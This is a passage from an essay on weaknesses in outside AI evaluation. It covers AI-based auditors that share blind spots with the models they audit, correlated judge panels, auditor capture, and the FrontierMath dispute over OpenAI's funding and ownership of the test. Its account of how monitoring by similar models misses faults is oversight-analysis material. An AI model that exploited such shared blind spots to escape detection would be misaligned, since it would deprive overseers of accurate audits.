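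AI audits carry a risk that ethics boards don't have in this form, because the auditor may use AI that shares weaknesses with the AI being audited. METR used AI to read long records from OpenAI's agents, and other evaluators will probably do the same. Suppose the audited AI and the auditor's AI each miss 10 percent of faults. The auditor's AI will catch 90 percent of the faults the other missed if their mistakes are unrelated, but only about 10 percent if 90 percent of each one's misses come from a shared weakness.

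More reviewers don't necessarily solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that gave only about as much information as two independent judges. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula for the number of effectively independent opinions is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be equivalent to only two independent ones.

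Their calculations suggest that shared technology matters more than payment. In their main example, an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family detects and reports, for most types of fault, about 9 percent of the faults the company missed. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records detects and reports at least 52 percent. But they acknowledge that they chose the inputs rather than measuring them.

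Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm hired by the audited company will report 90 percent of the faults it finds, and this input matters a great deal for evaluator shopping and capture. Gujarat's client-paid auditors reported only about one particulate violation in eight. At that rate, an outside firm with the best technology and evidence would report about 10 percent of the hardest types of fault instead of 77 percent, while a firm appointed by a third party would still report 86 percent. The Gujarat auditors were badly underpaid, so AI evaluators may be much more honest. But nobody has measured the reporting rate in AI, and the ranking of the three risks depends on it.

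The grades would be useful as disclosure, especially if evaluators published all three. The overall grade is too coarse to serve as a pass mark, because in the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch between 0 and 52 percent of the hardest faults.

### FrontierMath and other financial ties

The best-known dispute over money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's support for the benchmark until about the same time, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know about OpenAI's role.

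OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch held back a separate set to check for this. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems.

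Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems, a lower score than in OpenAI's December test. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch helped it, because the tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing power. But the case shows that a client can gain an advantage by owning the test, even if the evaluator marks every answer honestly, and that a contract can keep the public from knowing about it.

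Evaluators are also tied to AI companies through careers and funding. Bak-Coleman points out that Page Hedley, who heads AI Evaluator Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also traces money from investors in AI companies to the charities that fund evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small group of recurring donors, companies and governments paid for much of the outside evaluation work, and that some developers funded organisations that helped evaluate them. These ties could make an evaluator more lenient, but neither source shows that they did.

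There appears to be no documented case of a developer buying a favourable verdict on a frontier model. But this is weak reassurance, because most contracts are confidential and hardly anyone repeats an evaluator's tests. Nobody seems to have run an undercover test like GAO's on AI evaluators.
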